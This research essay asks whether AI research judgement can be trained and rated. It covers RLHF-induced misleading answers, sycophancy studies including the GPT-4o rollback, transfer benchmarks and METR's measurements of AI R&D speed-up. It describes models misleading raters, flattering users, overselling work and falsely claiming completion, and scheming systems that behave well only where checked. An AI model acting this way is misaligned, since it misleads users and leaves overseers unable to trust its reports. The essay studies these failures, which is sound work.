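Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, because people with little time cannot check a long text either. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned this, and that no sensible developer would train a model on questions it cannot answer. Chandna and colleagues have the stronger argument about ordinary training. The original study is no longer evidence that training on human ratings usually makes models more misleading, and the replication suggests that a policy will learn to answer correctly when it can get more reward by doing so.

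But the critics did not repeat the human evaluation, the programming task or the training with the other reward model. They also do not dispute that the original policy's wrong answers fooled people more often after training, even though the policy had learned only from a reward model or a simulated rater.

### Flattery as a learned response

Chat assistants provide evidence from ordinary training, because they often tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants it tested. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to have written it, and less if the user disliked it. They often abandoned correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?", and one of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A scientist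 who asked such an assistant to criticise a favourite hypothesis would get a biased opinion.

To find out whether human ratings encourage this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from data Anthropic had used to train its assistants. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then worked out which features predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

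In a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues took 266 common misconceptions and compared corrections with persuasive answers that agreed with the mistake. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the flattering answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time. People also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Pride does not explain their errors, because these raters were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs. They could not always tell which answer was true.

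Flattery was already present before Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, and some kinds increased during it. But two kinds decreased when the team used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how the same process can push in both directions. When a user holds a false belief, an answer can either agree or correct it. If every agreeing answer earns Δ more reward than every correcting one, training with a drift penalty of weight β changes the odds of agreement as follows:

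$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before training} \times e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

A policy that agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time has odds of 0.25. If Δ and β are both 1, training raises its rate of agreement to 40%. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.25), the rate rises to 93%. So a modest bias in the reward can turn an occasional fault into the policy's normal behaviour. But if the reward is 1 higher for correcting a false belief than for agreeing with it, the same weaker penalty reduces agreement to less than 1%. A policy that never agrees with false beliefs has odds of zero, and the formula leaves them at zero. The objection to Cotra's argument, that training cannot reinforce a lie the policy never tells, is therefore correct in principle, but training can make a rare lie common if the reward for lying is large enough.

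Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction with public reward models. For each question that contained a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. A reward model can therefore score corrections higher on most questions and still train a policy to agree with false beliefs on a large minority. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) similarly found that people's choices favour agreement much more in some cases than in others, often where the user is right and agreement is appropriate.

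Ratings can also reward vagueness. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that, in experiments, training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On political questions, the training also increased weasel words by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by about 6.1%.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against blaming ratings for flattery. It measured flattery on three benchmarks at every stage of training for three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After learning to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the flattery they showed after preference training. Preference training increased flattery in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions,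 11.7 points, came from a later stage that used automatically checked rewards.

These results show that removing biased ratings would not remove flattery, but they are weaker evidence on whether training finds and exploits raters' mistakes. All three models learned from a fixed set of choices, whereas a policy in the full training loop has many more chances to come across a fault. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that larger models, which had already been through preference training, wrote many of the example answers. Some of the flattery could therefore have come indirectly from human ratings.

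### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' feedback probably made the problem worse because it can favour agreeable answers.

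Before the release, results from OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but none explicitly reported flattery, and OpenAI's release checks included no test for it. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable figures rather than the testers' impressions. The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, says the company had relied too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI later promised to test for flattery and to block releases over such behaviour even when user trials look good.

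The user trial could not have corrected the reward, because both measured much the same thing, whether users liked the answers. Users who liked being agreed with gave the new answers a thumbs up in training, and liked the resulting model in the trial. The episode is a realistic case of the problem Casper and colleagues describe, in which approval is both the training signal and the test. It does not isolate the effect of user feedback, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison with only that feedback removed.

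Users have a reason to favour flattery that hired raters lack, because they are judging answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues expect training to produce more flattery when the person who wrote the request also rates the answer, but they have not tested this. Chandna and colleagues make a similar distinction, and accept that training on users' feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in commercial products. Using trained raters removes some of this bias, but they can still be fooled, as the misconceptions test showed.

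The same distinction applies to research. A scientist who rates ideas for their own project is like a user, and may reward a plan for confirming what they already believe. A scientist who reviews plans for somebody else's project is closer to a hired rater. The weekly thumbs up or down that Patel proposes would also come from users, who may like being told their project is going well.

### Research plans without an answer key

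Wen and colleagues could detect the false approvals in their experiment only because they knew the right answers. Without those answers, they would have reported that training raised human approval by 6 to 14 points. Studies of research plans usually report this kind of result, so the plans that experts preferred in Goel and colleagues' study may have been better, more persuasive or both.

The faults that Chandna and colleagues found also make the reading experiment more relevant to research. The policy had to argue for an answer without most of the story, and the reward model had to judge the argument without any of it. Research plans are similarly written and judged without the study's results. In the repaired experiment, the policy could increase its reward by reading the story carefully, but a policy that proposes a ten-year biology programme has no equivalent text to read.

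The comparison is imperfect because raters can check some parts of a plan, such as its controls, and training would probably improve those. For parts they can judge only by impression, such as how important a result would be, training is more likely to teach the policy to make a good impression.

Trainers could check for this without waiting to see how plans turn out. They could take plans from before and after training, insert the same kinds of flaw into each set, and see whether raters catch fewer in the later plans. If the catch rate fell from 70% to 52%, about as much as in the programming task, about 115 flawed plans from each set would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. This test would take a small fraction of the work of carrying out the plans.

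However, it would cover only flaws that somebody had thought to insert, and the ones training leaves behind may be different. Wen and colleagues had this problem with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector was nearly perfect at recognising bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on programs from their own model, which nobody had trained to deceive.

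## Whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to research judgement

If training on human ratings leaves in the flaws that raters miss, trainers could stop asking people to rate the hardest work. They could instead train the policy on checkable tasks, such as proofs, programs and short experiments, and hope that it becomes a better judge of research in general. A policy that has run thousands of experiments might learn to distrust surprising results, start with the explanation that is easiest to check, and drop an approach that isn't working. A scientist choosing a ten-year project needs the same habits. If they carry over, it matters much less that nobody can reliably rate the choice of project.

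### Trusting the process instead of the output

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that people can evaluate research by examining the output, for example by checking a paper's argument, or by examining the process that produced it. A patient who cannot assess a diagnosis relies on the process when they trust a doctor with a good record. To evaluate an AI system this way, researchers would study how it behaves on tasks they can grade well and use this to predict how it will behave on tasks they grade badly. Carlsmith thinks such behavioural tests could be very powerful even if nobody understands the system's internal workings, except when the system is scheming, because it might then behave well only where people can check.

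Carlsmith is most hopeful about work that improves a clear metric, followed by "normal science", where experiments and mathematics eventually expose bad ideas. Conceptual research, such as philosophy, is harder because people can evaluate it only by thinking about it. Carlsmith would automate experimental work first and use it to study how far skill carries over to conceptual research.

Leike relies less on transfer. *Alignment is not solved* lists parts of alignment research where progress can already be measured, including the weak-to-strong problem that Anthropic's agents worked on. Elsewhere, Leike suggests writing a rubric, training against it and revising it until it is hard to game. If research judgement were still a bottleneck, trainers could collect examples of good judgement for models to imitate. Leike adds that decisions requiring this judgement take up only a small fraction of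 the time Anthropic's researchers spend on alignment. That fraction may understate their importance, since one bad choice of project can waste months of careful work.

Leike's best guess is that Anthropic made so little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria because the tasks for which it had reliable labels may not benefit from reasoning. If so, there is also less reason to hope that skills learned on checkable tasks will transfer, since better reasoning is a large part of what models gain from training on mathematics and code.

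A more basic objection is that we can't measure transfer to a task that nobody can grade. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model could predict their results perfectly and still design bad tests. Models write well, but Bowkis and colleagues attribute this to people's ratings of similar writing, which are reliable, rather than to transfer from mathematics.

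AI systems also seem to behave worse as tasks get harder. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger and harder tasks. The essay draws on its author's own experience using them.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) measured transfer directly in small models of up to 8 billion parameters. Training on chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics with automatic checks. Training with automatic checks soon stopped improving answers to open-ended requests, whatever requests the models practised on, and further gains required a reward model. Skill therefore spread more easily from rated tasks to checkable ones than the other way round, which is the opposite of what is needed for checkable tasks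 to teach research judgement. However, the models gave single answers without extended reasoning, and AI judges graded the open-ended ones. These judges may favour the same features as reward models, so the results are better evidence of approval than of progress towards the true goal.

### Choosing experiments for a fixed problem

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of research judgement, choosing experiments once someone else has chosen the problem. They wrote eight new AI research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts, and kept the details secret so that no model could learn the solutions.

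The model under test acts as the researcher. It describes each experiment in words rather than code, and a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carries it out and reports the result. The model then decides what to try next. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip, or after 120 hours overall. Every model has the same coding agent, so differences in the results should come mainly from how well the models choose and interpret experiments.

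Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits with the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each problem, after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading about the field, and the best attempt became the baseline. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The measure of judgement was the computing time a model saved:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing hours the expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{computing hours the model needs to reach the same score}}$$

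A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3, which is like matching the expert's final score after about 17 hours instead of 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 is probably better than the baseline, but the margin is uncertain. It refused to attempt one of the eight problems, and leaving that problem out for everyone barely changed the result. Opus 5.5's attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

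The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. But their final scores, relative to the experts' scores, doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant change in the trend (p = 0.12).

The two measures can diverge because progress slows late in an attempt. Suppose an expert finishes with a score of 1, and by then each doubling of computing time adds only 0.1. A model that is always 0.1 ahead reaches 1 in half the time, so its multiplier is 2, but its final score is only 1.1. The multiplier can therefore grow rapidly while the final research improves much more slowly.

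The models did well by combining and adapting known methods. An AI classifier with web access examined 540 of their final submissions and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. It found none in the experts' submissions either, so these problems may not require new methods. The strongest experts were better at recognising when an improvement was due to luck. They measured how much the results of identical runs varied and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

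Jaffe and Sherburn also made versions of four problems in which the researcher did not know how submissions would be scored and received no scores along the way. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, chance could explain either drop. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their scores. But if the drops are real, about half of the models' measured advantage depends on having a clear target.

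Agents did much worse on a broader task that required them to find a promising idea as well as refine it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This was an early test and used only one paper.

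None of this shows how Opus 5.5 acquired its skill. Jaffe and Sherburn think developers may not yet be training directly for experimental judgement. If so, the improvement is a by-product of other training, and some skill has transferred. But it has transferred only to problems that are themselves easy to check, where scoring a submission usually took less than ten minutes.

### Proposals compared with later research

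A researcher's choice of problem can't be scored within ten minutes, so Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI proposals with what human researchers did next in *IdeaTaste*. They collected the literature of four fields of computing up to the end of 2025 and had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals from it. They then looked for the same ideas in papers published in those fields between January and August 2026.

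To compare ideas, a language model summarised each document's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model judged which of these matched between documents, and rarer kinds of match counted for more. The human standard was how well the 2026 papers matched one another. On average, the proposals reached 26% of that standard for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals still left a large gap.

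Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models can find the directions a field works on but struggle to turn them into concrete approaches. Their figures support only part of this conclusion. In machine learning systems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals on assigned topics matched the approaches of 0.1% of the human papers, against a human standard of 4.0%. The proposals also missed most of the problems, matching those of only 1.8% of the papers, against a standard of 28.3%.

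The models covered a field's directions well only when the researchers assigned them topics. When DeepSeek chose its own topics in automated research, its proposals covered 36 kinds of task, while as many human papers covered 200. The models therefore also seem weak at choosing what to study.

Matching what a community published is an imperfect test of whether a proposal is good, because researchers follow fashions and a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would score nothing. To see whether the models had found such overlooked ideas, 11 reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing their source. The papers averaged 71 out of 100 for expected success and the proposals 50. Proposals that matched no human paper scored lowest, at 47, so the reviewers did not see them as good ideas that researchers had overlooked.

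However, the reviewers labelled the proposals as AI-written 86% of the time, which may have influenced their scores. The human researchers had also been able to discard approaches that failed before writing their papers, whereas nobody has carried out the AI proposals.

Individual models' results show how far matching can differ from quality. The match figures below are averages across the four fields and come from the version of the test in which agents could read one another's proposals.

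| Who wrote the documents | Match with the ideas in 2026 papers | Reviewers' overall rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2% | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4% | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9% | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5% | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3% | 46.9 |
| Human researchers | 12.3% | 49.5 |

The models whose proposals more closely matched published ideas tended to get lower ratings. Vague proposals may match more papers, which would explain some of this. Each model's rating is based on only about 16 proposals, but a trainer who used the match as a reward would risk favouring the model that reviewers liked least. The six models do not include the leaders on TasteVal, so the low scores are weak evidence of what Opus 5.5 would propose.

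### Better designs but weaker questions

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) uses SnyderBench to test both skills in the same proposals. Hall and Myers gave 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist who had supervised Hall. They then asked each model 15 times to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics. Graders compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were AI models and others were PhD candidates who did not know Snyder's work well. For each pair, they chose which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach them more about something important.

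GPT-4's designs won only 9% of the time, but almost all the leading models released since January 2026 beat Snyder's papers on design. 杨亮 (Yang Liang, 2026), in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, says OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of the time. On the importance of the question, no OpenAI model won more than half of its comparisons, and only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was clearly better than Snyder's papers.

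The same models produced both results, so differences between models cannot explain the gap. Study design has recognised standards. For example, a study of a new voting law must separate the law's effect from the effects of other differences between states that passed it and states that did not. Early models often only compared the two groups of states. The 2026 models looked for natural experiments, in which events outside the researchers' control make the groups comparable.

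This may be the best evidence so far that skill learned on checkable tasks can carry over to other work, because no program can mark a political science research design right or wrong. But developers may have trained the models on experts' ratings of similar designs. Many of Snyder's papers are also decades old, and methods for identifying causes have improved since.

The result for questions is harder to interpret, because the human graders did not agree consistently about which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a political science question is a meaningful target, or whether people value a question partly because a person asked it. Graders who chose at random would have given every model about half the wins, so a model that consistently does worse must be losing because of a preference that at least some graders share, though that preference could be a prejudice.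 The evidence from AI safety is no clearer, since even the best model Baig and colleagues tested only narrowly beat chance.

Feedback probably explains much of the difference between the skills. A model can discard a poor experiment the same day, and a reviewer can point to the flaw in a design. But a political scientist who picks an unimportant question may find out only years later, when nobody has used the answer. Trainers therefore have few reliable examples of good and bad questions for a model to learn from.

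### How to test transfer directly

Researchers could measure transfer by training a model only on questions that resolve quickly and testing it on questions that take years. The quick questions might ask which of two methods will do better on a benchmark next month. The slow ones might ask which of two lines of research will have produced more findings that other laboratories can repeat ten years later. The comparison needs an untrained copy of the model and a copy trained on other slow questions:

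$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{accuracy after quick questions} - \text{accuracy untrained}}{\text{accuracy after slow questions} - \text{accuracy untrained}}$$

Suppose an untrained copy of the model answers 55% of the slow test questions correctly, a copy trained on quick questions answers 65%, and a copy trained on slow questions answers 75%. Training on quick questions then gives half the improvement that training on slow questions does. Testing a fourth copy, trained only on mathematics, would show whether the second copy learned anything from the quick research questions beyond general reasoning.

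Detecting a rise from 55% to 65% would take about 375 independent questions for each copy. These would be difficult to find because many questions about AI research in 2012 depended on whether neural networks would keep improving. A model that guessed that correctly would seem to have excellent judgement on all of them.

The answers used to test transfer also must not be in the model's training data. The training data of a model released in 2026 includes what happened to the research ideas of 2012. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing transfer on research completed after a model's training data ends, and using weaker models with older data so that more research qualifies. But skill may transfer less in an old, weak model than in a new one.

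Nobody appears to have tested this on research questions, but studies of forecasting come close. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained small models on about 50,000 questions drawn from news up to April 2025 and tested them on events from May to August. The models' calibration, meaning how well their stated confidence matched how often they were right, also improved on other kinds of test. The skill did transfer, but the main test covered events only a few months ahead.

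In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a trained model with 30 billion parameters scored 56.4 on short-range forecasts and 52.3 on long-range ones. GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model, scored 48.9 and 57.4. Training seems to have helped less with long-range forecasts, where feedback takes longer, though the two models also differ in other ways.

A mathematical result about forecasting gives another reason for caution. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) considers models that predict physical and other changing systems one step at a time, and proves that training on long forecasts also gives good short ones, while training on short forecasts gives worse long ones. Long forecasts are harder to learn from, so trainers cannot simply switch to them. The proof does not cover choosing research projects, which is a very different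 task.

The direct test is getting harder to run on the best models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that training data now extends closer to a model's release, and that newer models replace each model sooner. This leaves mostly short-range questions for testing, and success on those may not predict success on long-range ones. A developer could record a current model's research choices and grade them in 2036, but it would have stopped using the model long before then.

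## Whether the pace of scientific advance can be rated

Trainers could reward an AI system for faster scientific progress, their ultimate goal, instead of grading its individual research choices. Each quarter, a panel of scientists would score how far a field had advanced, and the system's reward would be the increase in that score. The system could pursue any project, and nobody would have to specify what makes a project good.

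The panel's job would be much harder than rating a plan. Suppose the system helps chemists find a new battery material. The panel has to judge whether the material performs as reported, and how much a better battery matters compared with everything else in chemistry. It also has to estimate when chemists would have found the material without the system. If a rival laboratory was six months from the same result, the system sped up the discovery by only six months. The panel then has to divide the credit between the system and the chemists who chose the problem and ran the tests.

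Reviewers already judge the soundness and importance of papers, though inconsistently. The other two judgements are harder because nobody can observe the same quarter with and without the AI.

### How many scores it would take

Suppose the panel scores a field's total progress each quarter with a standard error of 5 points. The field would advance 1 point a quarter without the AI, and the AI adds 0.2. A quarter's progress is the difference between two scores, each with its own error, so its standard error is

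$$\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2} \approx 7.1$$

This is about 35 times the AI's contribution. To detect 0.2 points at two standard errors, trainers have to average enough differences to bring the standard error down to 0.1:

$$n = \left(\frac{7.07}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 5{,}000$$

A single field that used each score only once would need 2,500 years to supply 5,000 independent differences. Even with that many, trainers would miss an effect of this size about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, they would need about 9,800 differences. The figure of 5,000 also assumes that trainers know the field would have advanced exactly 1 point without the AI. If they had to estimate that from similar fields without AI, they would need about 10,000 differences from fields with the AI and another 10,000 from fields without it.

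Because progress accumulates, the AI would have added 14 points after 71 quarters, enough to detect by comparing the first score with the last. Fitting a straight line to all the scores would shorten the wait to about 31 quarters, or nearly eight years. If the raters' errors were independent, a panel 100 times as large would have a standard error of 0.5, and 50 differences would be enough.

Neither remedy corrects errors that the raters share. If the panel became slightly easier to impress each year, its scores would rise just as they would if the AI were speeding up the field, and adding raters would only measure the false trend more precisely.

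The example also assumes that a point always stands for the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no such scale exists even for AI systems, which people can test directly. Unlike a one-degree rise in temperature, a one-point gain on a benchmark doesn't always represent the same increase in ability. Without a fixed unit, a panel could agree that a field had advanced in both of the last two years but not on which year it advanced faster.

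### Comparing Nobel-winning discoveries

Patrick Collison, an entrepreneur, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist, avoided the need for a fixed unit by asking scientists to choose between discoveries. *Science is getting harder*, by Clancy, describes their 2018 survey, in which physicists, chemists and life scientists picked the more important of two Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field. A physicist might have compared giant magnetoresistance (2007 prize) with the Compton effect (1927 prize). For each decade, Collison and Nielsen estimated how likely the scientists were to prefer one of its discoveries to those of other decades. Trainers also use pairwise choices to fit reward models.

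Physicists tended to prefer discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s to later ones. In chemistry and medicine, scientists slightly preferred the later discoveries. Collison and Nielsen concluded that science was producing less for the money spent on it, because the number of scientists and their funding had grown enormously while the best discoveries had become, at most, a little more important.

The survey measures the worth of the best discoveries, which is only part of the pace. A decade with ten great discoveries and a decade with three equally great ones would do equally well in the comparisons. Nobel committees also give out about the same number of prizes each year, however many discoveries scientists make. Older discoveries may have an advantage too, because physicists learn about them as students and have seen what followed from them.

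The results also stop at the end of the 1980s. Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018) quotes the finding that only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize by then, too few to judge the decade. Collison and Nielsen took this as a further sign of decline, but committees may have been waiting longer to award prizes. According to Clancy, about 90% of awards before the 1970s went to papers from the previous 20 years, compared with closer to 50% by 2015. If an AI system's reward depended on this kind of judgement, it would often arrive more than 20 years after the work.

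### Why other measures disagree

Economists measure the pace of research by its effects. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple equation:

$$\text{growth} = \text{number of researchers} \times \text{research productivity}$$

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Keeping up that rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes less than an eighteenth as much growth. In *The great productivity stagnation*, Warsh quotes their estimate that research productivity in the United States as a whole halves every 13 years.

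Research productivity can fall without progress slowing. The essay *Draft for comment* explains that ideas can become harder to find without growth stopping. If productivity halves while the number of researchers doubles, the pace stays the same. A panel asked about chips could therefore truthfully report either that progress was steady or that research had become far less effective.

The measured pace also depends on the choice of unit. Bloom and colleagues count a doubling from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 as the same progress as a doubling from 1 billion to 2 billion, although the second adds a million times as many transistors. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why percentage growth should be the benchmark. Research productivity has risen enormously if it is measured in added transistors.

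Another measure uses citations to estimate how far new work replaces old work. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, scored each paper as

$$D = \frac{n_{\text{new}} - n_{\text{both}}}{n_{\text{new}} + n_{\text{both}} + n_{\text{old}}}$$

Here n_new is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, n_both is the number that cite both, and n_old is the number that cite only its references. If these are 60, 20 and 20, the score is 0.4. A high score suggests that researchers no longer need the older work. The average score fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in each broad field of science.

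Critics argue that much of this fall comes from the data. A paper with no recorded references gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because nobody can cite its references. Holst and colleagues (2024) found that databases list many older papers without references, which inflates the early averages. Park and colleagues replied that the decline remains after they account for such papers. Reference lists have also grown longer, so later papers are more likely to cite one of a paper's references, which tends to lower its score.

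The same discovery can score high on one of these measures and low on another. Physicists consider the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson a triumph, but the science writer Philip Ball lists it among great discoveries that have done little for economic growth. Its disruption score would probably be low, because papers that cite the discovery often also cite the 1960s theory that predicted the particle. Trainers who wanted faster science would have to decide which measure was closest to their true goal, and more accurate ratings would not settle that.

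### Whether people can feel a speed-up

People can misjudge how much AI speeds up their own work. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied experienced open-source programmers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

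METR (2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The 10 programmers who had taken part in the earlier study finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new ones finished 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning programmers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up by early 2026, so the 2025 slowdown no longer describes current tools.

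METR also considers the new figures unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed kept some tasks out of the study. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take them 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most. Lower pay may also have discouraged people. Some programmers found it hard to record their time because they did other work while an AI agent was running.

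A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated that AI sped up work by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks where programmers had expected it to save a lot of time. Programmers' expectations therefore seem somewhat informative, even though the 2025 trial showed that their overall impression could be wrong.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot that did not require anyone to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This result compares two AI models on a single task and cannot show how fast people would work without AI.

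AI also changes what people choose to do. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard may save days compared with building it by hand, but might never have built it without AI. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long software engineers' work would have taken without AI, and treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. For the same reason, METR asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much faster they worked.

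### How people judge the pace of AI research

AI research has better data on its own progress than most sciences, because developers can run every new model on the same tests. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

METR's main measure is a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled human needs. In January 2026, METR stressed that these estimates were imprecise. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Longer tasks would make the estimates for better models more precise, but someone has to time people doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates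 that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

Tasks that require judgement are even harder to include. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up.

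METR has also made the most thorough attempt so far to judge the pace of a whole research programme. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the evidence, which covers the same four judgements a panel rating a science would have to make.

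| Judgement | METR's evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic achieved | An index of benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models | Models are approaching the maximum score on many of the benchmarks |
| What the achievement is worth | Only results on well-specified tasks | The link to broader abilities is unclear |
| How much faster it came | Scores grew 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period | 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis; 1.4 times with other developers' models included |
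| What AI contributed | A guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration | METR calls this substantially uncertain |

If AI caused 80% of the acceleration in every case, it added 0.08 times the earlier pace at the low end of that range and 1.52 times at the high end, a 19-fold difference. METR relied on other evidence too, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of what METR's staff found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A panel rating chemistry or biology would have no single index to start from and could not spend eleven weeks inside every laboratory.

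Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company presents it as one way for outsiders to follow AI development inside laboratories. The share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to about 26% in August. A Chinese news report from IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how far AI had automated them.

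If Claude models overestimate Claude's role, the investigator and the grader may make the same mistake. The trend is more convincing than the exact percentage, because a constant bias would affect February and August alike. But the share measures who does the work, which is weak evidence of how fast the work advances, since Claude could lead every project at Anthropic while the company progressed at its old pace.

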